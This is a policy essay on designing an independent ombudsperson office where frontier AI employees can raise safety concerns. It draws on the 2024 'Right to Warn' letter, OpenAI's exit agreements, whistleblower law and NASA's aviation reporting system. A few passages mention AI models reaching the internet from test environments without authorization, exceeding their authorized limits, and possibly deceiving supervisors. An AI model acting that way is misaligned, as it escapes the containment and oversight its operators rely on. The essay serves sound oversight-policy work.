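# Proposals for an independent ombudsperson for frontier AI employees

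## What AI employees asked for in 2024

An ombudsperson for frontier AI employees would be someone outside the chain of command to whom people at the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models could bring safety concerns in confidence. A safety concern here is a worry that a company's AI work creates serious risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The best-known statement of the demand is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on June 4, 2024, by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories wanted a way to raise such concerns anonymously with company boards, regulators and an independent organization.

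The word ombudsperson covers several jobs. A public ombudsman, usually appointed by a parliament, investigates citizens' complaints about government bodies and recommends remedies. An organizational ombuds works within a company, university or agency, hears staff in confidence and helps them think through their options, generally without formally investigating or deciding anything. A speak-up guardian, a role best known from England's National Health Service, helps workers raise concerns and checks that managers respond. The signers of the 2024 letter never used the word ombudsperson. They wrote of "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", which could describe any of these roles or a body with far more power.

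### What staff can see and outsiders cannot

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but usually only insiders know how long the company tested it beforehand, which results worried the testers and who could copy the underlying files. The signers of the letter wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely different harms are, and have only weak duties to share any of it. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academic experts whom the state's governor had asked for advice, similarly found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed safety and security practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

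William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony that for long periods during his three years at the company, security holes would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024). Senator Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report in which OpenAI employees described hurried safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date the company had set for itself.

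Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave another example in a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Newspaper readers couldn't tell which account was right, but someone with access to the test records could probably have found out quickly.

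The information gap has persisted since the 2024 dispute. In September 2026, after a series of security incidents, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listing questions the company had not answered. He asked how often its models had reached the internet from training or test environments without authorization, what risk level the company had assigned to those models and when, and how many times in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authorized limits. Some employees presumably know some of the answers.

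### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

Much of the pay at an AI company comes as equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over years of service. When people left OpenAI, the company asked them to sign a general release that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity. The promise had no end date and, unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, covered criticism based on facts that were already public. In the Vox article that exposed the arrangement, quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, which largely explains why so few outsiders knew about it.

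Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and declined to sign. He said he would lose his vested equity, worth about US$1.7 million, sixty days after leaving. On May 11 he confirmed the refusal in an online comment and said the equity made up roughly 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which advises AI insiders with concerns. Piper's article followed on May 17. Altman apologized and wrote that he had not known of the provision, but within days Vox published leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo, carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives.

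OpenAI backed down on May 23. It told former employees in a memo, reported by NBC Los Angeles, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for cases where the non-disparagement obligation was mutual.

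OpenAI's retreat removed the most aggressive restriction but left the ordinary ones in place. Kokotajlo still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected statements from several people who had signed the exit paperwork. The most useful for designing an ombudsperson's office came from Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to the AI testing group METR. She wrote that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her experience, the larger deterrents to criticism were confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person learned on the inside, and informal pressure, such as cooler research collaboration or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Researchers' own wish to remain neutral experts also deterred them. If Barnes is right, deleting a clause from the exit paperwork does little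 for an employee worried about an internal test result, who still needs someone they can lawfully tell.

### The letter and its four principles

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organized the group that published the letter twelve days after the memo. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. The published list has thirteen signers: four current and seven former OpenAI employees, and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. TIME also reported eleven signers from OpenAI, but the New York Times reported nine. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI; Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. He said that he had nothing to warn about and wanted to show that the demand applied to every frontier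 company. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
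3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns with the public or with any of those recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

Principle 2 is stricter than many summaries of it. The process must reach all three recipients, so a hotline that ends at the board would not be enough. OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" that had opened that spring. Seven weeks later, five US senators wrote to ask the company whom its reporting channels reported to (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

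The signers did not define "verifiably anonymous," but the natural reading is that an employee who makes a report should be able to check that nobody can trace it, without having to trust the employer's word. An episode from the same spring suggests why they cared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that he sent the board a memo about weak security, was officially warned for it, and later heard from the company that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was a leak of information. Mowshowitz, who recounts the episode, cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side.

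In Principle 4, the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process to all three recipients exists, employees should use it first. Until then, employees should keep their freedom to go to the public. Mowshowitz, drawing on explanations by Saunders and Ziegler, reads this as an incentive for companies to build such a process, because a company without one continues to face the possibility of public disclosure.

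Principle 4 also drew the sharpest objection from inside the industry. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, replied that confidential information from a frontier company can be dangerous in itself, that the signers wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose on their own judgement, and that product teams would stop inviting such people to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, another frontier AI company, disagreed with the last point, writing that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch. Mowshowitz thought Achiam exaggerated but still judged that the principle went too far, and he wanted a regulator that could take the information in confidence. Achiam's objection is strong against publication but much weaker against a private channel to people whom both sides trust with hazardous details, which is a good part of the case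 for having an office at all.

The signers left nearly all of the design open. They did not say who should host or pay for the independent organization. They also did not specify its powers, so it might be able to demand documents and question managers, or only to listen and pass messages on. They referred to current and former employees but did not mention contractors.

They also did not say who decides whether a process is "adequate". This may be the most important gap, since the bargain in principle 4 depends on that decision. A company could declare its own hotline adequate and accuse anyone who then speaks publicly of breaking the bargain, so the principle could end up suppressing dissent. An employee could also call every process inadequate. Neither is a suitable judge, and the letter names no one else.

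### Dangerous but legal

The signers objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the most important protection for staff at frontier AI companies as of mid-2025 was California's general whistleblower statute, which covered only reports that someone had broken a law.

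They illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test then shows that, if users make some effort to get around its safeguards, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds protections that its own employees think are easy to circumvent, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. An inventive prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then nobody can say with confidence that the company has broken the law. An employee who reported the results privately to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired her. Without the false public statements, the legal case would be even weaker, although the model would be just as dangerous.

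Lawmakers have closed this kind of gap elsewhere. US law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. California has since extended some protection to AI staff. Bullock and Arnold also warn that a very broad law would let a disgruntled employee carry trade secrets to a competitor. The federal bill they favour therefore protects reports made inside the company or to government officials, but not reports to watchdog groups. That exclusion would matter a good deal to an independent office without government status.

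In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Those rules gave the agency grounds to act, but it would have been unclear where to send a complaint that OpenAI had tested a model too hastily.

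### The critics, and Saunders's request

Some readers thought the letter was about the wrong thing. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, had expected a detailed warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found a text about regulations and non-disclosure agreements. He accepted that legal protection was necessary but wanted the signers to speak up first and accept the consequences. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton also noticed how few details the signers offered. The only specific complaint he could find in the New York Times article was the disputed Bing test. He acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

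Hammond's advice to speak anyway is hard to accept as a general policy. It limits warnings to people who can afford to lose most of what they own, and it would make confidential technical details public, which is what Achiam feared. The complaint about substance is fairer. The letter contains no worked examples, so it gives little idea of whether an office would typically hear about stolen model files, a skipped test, or a general feeling that the company is moving too fast.

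In his testimony to senators on September 17, 2024, Saunders described security holes and the fate of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had created to find ways of controlling AI systems that could manipulate or deceive their human supervisors. He said that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, and that the team no longer existed. It is not obvious that any of this broke a law. Saunders said that if legislators wanted insiders to report problems, they had to make it safe and easy by providing "a clear point of contact" and legal protection. He also supported a proposal by two senators for an independent oversight organization, but did not say whether the point of contact should be part of it.

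## Deciding what the office should do with a concern

Once an employee gets in touch, the "clear point of contact" that Saunders asked senators for could advise her, receive and record her concern, investigate whether it is true, or champion it. Championing a concern means pressing it until someone with authority to act gives an answer.

| Function | Powers | Information | Staff | What it leaves undone |
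|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | None over the company, but a promise of confidentiality that would survive a legal challenge | The employee's question, which can be general | People who know the technical subject or can find someone who does | Nobody checks the facts, and the company may never hear of the concern |
| Receive and record | The legal right to accept what an employee may lawfully disclose | A specific account of what happened, when, and who else knows | Intake staff who can protect identities and spot similar reports | Nobody establishes whether the account is true |
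| Investigate | A right to see documents and interview staff, under a contract or a law | The company's own test results and correspondence, some of them dangerous if they spread | Investigators and technical experts whom the company trusts with secrets | Managers can ignore the finding |
| Champion | Access to the board or a regulator, a deadline for the reply, and somewhere to go if none comes | The findings and the company's response to them | A senior person who can contradict an executive and has time to follow up | The decision still belongs to the company or the regulator |

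The difficulty increases most when the office goes from recording concerns to investigating them. It can advise people and store their reports without the company's agreement, but it needs that agreement to read a test log.

Some of these functions also conflict. An adviser earns trust partly by keeping no records, but without records the office can't notice that three people from the same company have raised the same worry. A reasonable compromise is to keep no file on requests for advice and let employees choose when to put something on record. Investigating and championing also conflict, because an investigator has to stay open to the possibility that the employee is wrong. The office can limit that problem by insisting on a reasoned answer to the employee's concern without arguing for the employee's view, and by accepting that the answer might be that the risk is tolerable.

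### Frazier's hotline

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a confidential advice service in *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). Employees could ask expert volunteers for a "gut check" on a worry before taking any formal step. Frazier draws on Saunders, who, in Frazier's reading, wanted feedback from a neutral expert and found the idea of calling a government official intimidating. This is consistent with what Saunders told the Senate the same month, since a person may want an official contact for concerns he is sure of and still need an informal conversation to become sure.

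Many insiders seem to be in that position. In an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AIWI's founder Karl Koch described early results from a survey of staff at frontier companies. About half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. None was confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it, and more than 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. These figures are a rough guide, since the survey was still running and AIWI had shared the links partly through its own network. AIWI has since begun another survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report.

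Frazier leaves open how the hotline would escalate a concern, keep it confidential and recruit its volunteers. The gap on escalation is serious, though it would worry me more if Frazier presented the hotline as a complete answer.

If an employee reports a real and imminent danger to a volunteer who can only confirm that it sounds bad, the employee is no closer to reaching someone who can stop it.

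Confidentiality proved awkward when Zach Stein-Perlman tried a version of the idea. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, he offered staff at five AI companies confidential calls about what those companies were doing on safety. He also offered to introduce anyone who knew of wrongdoing to employment lawyers and former employees. When a reader asked whether he had strong evidence that people could trust him with secrets, given how much they would be risking, he replied that he couldn't really demonstrate it and that ideally he would have a proper system for anonymous communication.

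### Third Opinion

AIWI, then called OAISIS, built a service around such a system. It announced the launch on December 12, 2024, in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). The service is free, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* page describes the process:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential facts and nothing that identifies her or her employer. AIWI suggests imagining that a knowledgeable colleague reads it, and asking whether he could work out the source.
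2. She submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AIWI stores no contact details, so she has to log back in to look for a reply.
3. She and AIWI's staff refine the question, normally on an anonymous call with the camera off.
4. They choose experts together. She can suggest names and can refuse any expert whose identity she doesn't know. AIWI asks what type of organization she works for, so that it can pick people without ties to it.
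5. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI passes their answers to her and carries follow-up questions back.
6. She decides what to do next. AIWI can introduce her to a support organization with lawyers, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates this with Tom, an invented employee who knows that his company does not publish its model evaluations and wonders whether he is overreacting. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. The staff help him ask instead what criteria labs should use, when they should hold results back, and what public precedents exist. Three researchers reply over about three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue inside his company for a policy change.

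Tom can ask his question without giving any identifying facts because it concerns a practice common to many companies. If someone asked about a strange result from one unreleased model, removing those facts would also remove the details an expert most needs. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. OAISIS's launch post, *Launching Third Opinion*, concedes that a court might force OAISIS to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, which is one reason OAISIS tells people to leave out confidential facts.

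The post describes Third Opinion as "not quite" a whistleblowing service. If an employee is still worried after experts answer her question, AIWI offers to help her find specialized lawyers and, where the law permits, introduces the lawyers to those experts. This gives the lawyers technical help but gives no one the right to inspect the company.

AIWI does not appear to have published usage figures for Third Opinion, so outsiders can't tell how many questions it has answered. AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* collects 22 cases of people who spoke up, but it doesn't count the service's users. Other support groups release some figures. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that requests for help more than tripled in 2025 and that technology and AI made up 11 percent of the cases it supported.

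### Where advice runs out

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, had his own concern in 2022, when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures were ineffective. He asked whether OpenAI had a launch date, or a standard of control it would meet before launching, and the company would not tell him. Labenz consulted friends in AI safety and took the matter to the board. He says OpenAI then dismissed him from the testing program. A few weeks later the company launched ChatGPT, using a weaker model with better controls. Labenz concluded that OpenAI had better answers than it had been willing to give him.

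This is one man's account, and he has donated to AIWI and helped it raise money. But it shows the limit of expert advice. His friends could judge what he had seen but could not know what OpenAI was planning. Someone with access to the launch plans could have told him, in confidence, that part of his worry was out of date, and could have pursued the rest.

Advice is also a poor fit for people who have already raised a concern with their managers. They may need an answer from the company more than another opinion on whether their question is a good one. Koch recalled figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission suggesting that more than 70 percent of those who went to the agency had first raised the matter internally.

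### Which concerns count

An advice service can have a wide remit, and Third Opinion takes questions on subjects from shutdown mechanisms to political donations. An office that investigates needs a narrower remit, or personnel disputes and policy disagreements will use up its time.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, offers useful wording. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it covers reports of broken federal rules, failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, and security lapses that could allow theft of the technology. The danger must be to public safety, public health or national security. The bill was still awaiting a vote in August 2026, when Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* described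 a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill.

That wording would work as a threshold for an investigation but would be a bad condition for advice. Employees often seek advice because they can't tell whether a danger is substantial.

A broken company promise should count as evidence of danger, but the office should not require one. Otherwise, a company could narrow the office's remit by deleting its own commitments. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly asked the state's experts to make clear that legal protection should not depend on a violation of internal policy, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

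### How sure the employee must be

Grassley's bill requires a reasonable belief, as AIWI notes in its comparison of the bill with best practice. In US whistleblower law, this generally means that the employee believes what she reports and that someone with her training and the same facts could believe it too. She can meet this standard even if she turns out to be wrong. A good-faith standard usually requires less, mainly that she be honest.

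The office could require more certainty as its actions become more intrusive. It can advise an employee who has only an honest doubt, and it can record a concern based on her honest account of what she saw or heard. Before it demands a company's test logs, it should have reasonable grounds to think that a serious danger exists. When it takes a concern to the board, it should rely on its own findings. It should never demand proof from the employee, since the proof is often in files she has no right to copy.

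### Who may use the office

The office should accept concerns from former employees, who may still know about a danger but no longer have a manager to tell. It should also accept concerns from contractors, although the 2024 letter left them out. Grassley's bill covers both groups, and the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes extending protection to subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

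Outside evaluators are the harder case. AIWI complains that the bill "stops there", and its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting third parties that assess or manage critical AI risks. Koch said in 2025 that it was unclear whether evaluation companies could use OpenAI's internal reporting system. Evaluators also have a reason to keep quiet because they depend on the developer for future access to its models. An office that excluded them would have turned Labenz away.

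The guide describes a similar problem for employees whose job is to find faults. An employer may argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was "merely doing their job" and so was not a whistleblower. The office should still accept the tester's concern.

Opening the office to all these people would not by itself protect them from retaliation. An evaluator may be allowed to use the office but have no legal remedy if the developer cuts off her employer's access, and the office should tell her this before she gives any details. The caseload should be manageable. Koch estimated that the core group of insiders was a few thousand people worldwide, with more at the fringes, and guessed that there might be dozens of the most critical cases.

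### Three concerns, sorted

**Unpublished evaluations.** Tom needs advice. He knows the facts, but not what other companies do or what experts consider acceptable. If the answers alarm him, he can still make a report.

**Test findings that nobody follows up.** A tester may see that managers have not responded to problems her team found. AIWI gives this as an example of a comparatively small concern. Another team may have fixed the problems without telling her, and an outside expert could not know whether it had. The office should record her account, compare it with other reports from the same company and, if the problems were serious, investigate. The company's records would probably show whether they were fixed.

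In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattack case, an employee who reports a dangerous model shortly before its release needs the office to act as an advocate. The office would have to check the test results within days and take them to someone who can delay the release. If experts took three weeks to answer, the model could already be out, and a careful record would mostly help whoever later investigates the damage.

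## What aviation's confidential reporting systems offer as a template

Since April 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees something unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that licenses pilots and can penalize them, funds the system but has agreed not to ask for the reports. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

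### Why the FAA gave the job to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in Virginia through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal program, and United warned its other pilots. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from the early 2000s, recounts that no method existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

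NASA's accounts disagree about whether the FAA also knew of the incident. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared it only within the company. Connell (2017), then the system's director, wrote in her presentation *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that the FAA had the information too. In *Safety through confidentiality*, a 2018 interview for the US pilots' association AOPA, she added that the FAA had said it didn't know what to do with the information. If she is right, the regulator had the warning before the crash but no way to act on it. An AI office that only collected concerns could end up in the same position.

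The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if someone reported a violation within five days, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes or accidents. The FAA knew from an earlier program on near collisions that people's willingness to report depended heavily on anonymity. Yet reports went to its own headquarters, and it promised anonymity only to those who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

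Connell told AOPA in an interview that the scheme had received no reports after six months. She recalled the airline pilots' union telling the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information." She joined NASA some years after these events, so her figure is probably second-hand. But an earlier ASRS director, William Reynard, also described the industry's misgivings about giving sensitive reports to the agency that enforces the rules (in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*).

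The FAA then asked NASA, which had researchers on human error and no power over pilots, to take over. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) named NASA as the third party that would receive and analyze reports, starting April 15 of that year. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of its results.

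The FAA had already offered a generous waiver in 1975, but leniency alone had not persuaded pilots to report. The biggest change in 1976 was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, though pilots' unions and other industry groups also helped design the new system and recommended it to their members.

### One report, from form to database

Connell's presentation includes a report from an Airbus captain who saw a smoke warning for the rear cargo hold after parking at the gate. The crew followed the procedure, released extinguishing agent into the hold and evacuated the aircraft. The smoke turned out to be insecticide. Spraying the hold was routine, but nobody had told the crew.

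A captain in that position fills in a form online or on paper. The captain writes their name and contact details on an identification strip at the top and describes what happened below it. Airlines can also forward reports from their internal programs.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They look first for crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to other agencies with the reporter's name attached. They also look for hazards that need urgent attention and group reports about the same event.

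If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone only the captain. Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids staff from contacting other people to confirm or refute a report, and that the system has no resources for investigations.

The analyst then removes the identification strip and sends it back to the captain, stamped with the date, as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy, so the call has to come before this step. Staff also delete the names of people and companies, and replace the airport's name with a code such as ZZZ. They destroy the original report once they have finished with it.

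If the report describes a hazard, ASRS sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can act on it. In one case, pilots reported that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. ASRS issued an alert, which also reached the state's energy commission, and the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

Analysts classify the more useful reports using standard terms and add them to a public database. According to AOPA, about 7 percent of reports appear online. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, reprints excerpts as lessons for other crews. Reynard also stressed that each reporter received a letter of thanks and a copy of the newsletter with the returned strip, because people stop reporting when nobody acknowledges them.

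ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and its record on alerts is mixed. By Connell's count, it issued 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 responses. In about a third of the responses, the recipient had acted or started to act because of the alert. In another 15 percent, action had begun before the alert arrived. Recipients disputed the facts in 21 percent of responses and found too little information to act on in 13 percent. A system that forwards claims without checking them will get some replies like these. In aviation that is often tolerable, because an airport manager who doubts a report about a confusing taxiway can go and look at it. If an AI ombudsperson sent a company an unchecked report, only the company would be able to verify it.

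### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA offers two kinds of protection, which Reynard distinguishes by their legal names. Under use immunity, the FAA will not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, a promise it put into a regulation in 1979. Under transactional immunity, the reporter escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

The second protection has strict conditions. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which remains in force, the agency may still find that someone broke a rule. It will not fine the person or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

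1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and nothing that shows she is unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

A person who files a report with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System gets back a stamped identification strip as proof that she filed. Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential, and they carry neither protection from use in enforcement nor a waiver of penalties. A separate program covers air traffic controllers.

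The waiver was broader until July 1979, when the FAA tightened it after a dispute over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program. He thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but that a ban on using reports against the people who filed them was essential. AOPA's article supports his view that a system could succeed without a waiver, since about 42 percent of reports did not involve a broken rule and those reporters had no penalty to avoid. That is encouraging for an AI office, which could offer little leniency.

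### Reports, staff and money

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's briefing. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, and ASRS issued 36 alerts that month.

In 2018 AOPA counted only 28 full-time and part-time employees on the system's staff, all working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. They included young pilots from San Jose State University who helped with the first screening. The system received 94,302 reports in 2017, or about 3,400 per employee. NASA bars analysts and managers from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organizations, so it relies largely on retired professionals.

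Connell told AOPA that funding had been flat since 1997. Neither her interview nor NASA's briefing gives the annual cost. The FAA pays for operations, and NASA pays for the director to protect the system's independence. An organization can therefore fund a reporting office without seeing the reports it receives, but twenty years of flat funding show that such an office has little control over its budget.

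NASA lists similar systems in about a dozen other places. The oldest is Britain's CHIRP, an independent charity that dates from 1982. With the reporter's consent, a charity could take a concern back to the company and return with an answer, which ASRS's mandate forbids. It would also need income, and a regulator or industry that funded it could threaten to withdraw the money. NASA's list does not cover CHIRP's funding or its dealings with companies, so anyone citing CHIRP as a precedent for an AI office would first need to check both with CHIRP.

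### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Wei and Heim (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to an agency that is not a regulator, and cite Shrishak (2023) and Croxton and colleagues (2024) among the writers who want AI incident reporting to follow the FAA's voluntary programs.

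Wei and Heim are not sure that AI should follow aviation's model. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Harms from general-purpose AI also spread across many industries, whereas aviation incidents stay within one. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. If AI companies cooperated as closely with their regulator as airlines do with the FAA, the regulator could end up serving the companies.

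The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and had NASA, which already received the aviation reports, run it. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Trust in NASA was evidently not enough to secure wide participation.

ASRS accepts a pilot's report whether or not her airline approves, and the FAA's waiver applies across the country, which may help explain the result. A system that waits for companies to enrol lets each company keep its employees out. An AI office should therefore accept concerns from employees of any company from its first day, even if only some companies have promised not to retaliate, and it should tell each person which protections she has.

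Wei and Heim also found that few systems combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable for them, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more freely when nobody will be punished, but accountability may require a penalty. Wei and Heim suggest that governments might need several systems, each with one aim. Their analysis leaves out whistleblowing, which would make up most of an ombudsperson's harder cases.

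### Who could punish an AI employee

According to Connell's presentation, ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. Its reporters mostly describe events they took part in. Reynard found human errors in more than 70 percent of reports, and most of their writers were frank about their own mistakes. AI employees would instead mostly report their superiors' decisions, such as a launch date that left too little time for testing.

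The FAA could credibly promise not to punish pilots who filed reports because it was the organization they feared, with the power to suspend their licences. AI researchers have no such licence to lose, but their employer can dismiss them, withhold equity or sue them for breach of confidence. The equivalent promise in AI therefore has to come from the company, or from a law that binds the company.

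Pilots wanted to report to an office that couldn't punish them. An AI employee has less reason to mind if the ombudsperson can punish her company, and might prefer it. The reason to withhold enforcement powers from the ombudsperson is instead that the company may be more willing to open its files to people who cannot fine it. Wei and Heim describe a similar effect at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. Its lack of power over companies has helped make its investigations more cooperative.

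A company could still offer valuable protection through use immunity, by promising not to ask the office for reports or base any discipline on them. But the FAA can act on violations it discovers elsewhere, and an AI company with the same freedom could dismiss a reporter and give a different reason. The dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows how hard it would be for outsiders to identify the real reason.

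The aviation bargain fits AI best when employees report their own mistakes. An engineer who misconfigures a test environment and lets a model reach the internet is in much the same position as a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude. The engineer's company could agree not to discipline employees for inadvertent errors they report within ten days, and the ombudsperson's office could warn other companies about the misconfiguration.

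Two of ASRS's exclusions would do harm if the office copied them unchanged. One of them denies the waiver of penalties for deliberate violations, because the person asking for leniency may have committed them. A manager's deliberate decision to ignore a test result is a central example of what an AI office should hear about, so its exclusion should cover only the reporter's own conduct.

The rule on crimes and accidents is more dangerous. It works in aviation partly because federal regulations define an accident, so a pilot can usually tell in advance whether she will lose her anonymity. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It can be just as unclear whether a company has broken the law, as in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack case. If the office passed names to prosecutors whenever a report suggested a crime, employees with the most serious concerns would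 have good reason not to report them. The office should ask for the reporter's consent before sharing her name, and tell her in advance about any situation in which the law could force it to disclose her name.

### A million reporters and a few thousand

Connell estimated that US aviation had about 1.14 million potential reporters, while Koch estimated that there are a few thousand AI insiders. In 2023 ASRS received roughly nine reports for every hundred potential reporters. At that rate, 3,000 AI insiders would submit about 280 reports a year. Over its lifetime ASRS has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, so at the same ratio the AI office would issue about one alert a year.

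The calculation is crude, because one pilot may file several reports and several people may report the same event. AI staff might also report only problems more serious than, for example, a badly painted taxiway. Even so, the calculation shows that an AI office could not work the same way as ASRS, which can leave single reports unchecked because patterns emerge from thousands of them. Reynard noted that reports that looked trivial alone could point to an important underlying problem when analysts read them together. With a few hundred reports spread over several companies, an AI office would find fewer patterns and would have to check whether individual reports were true.

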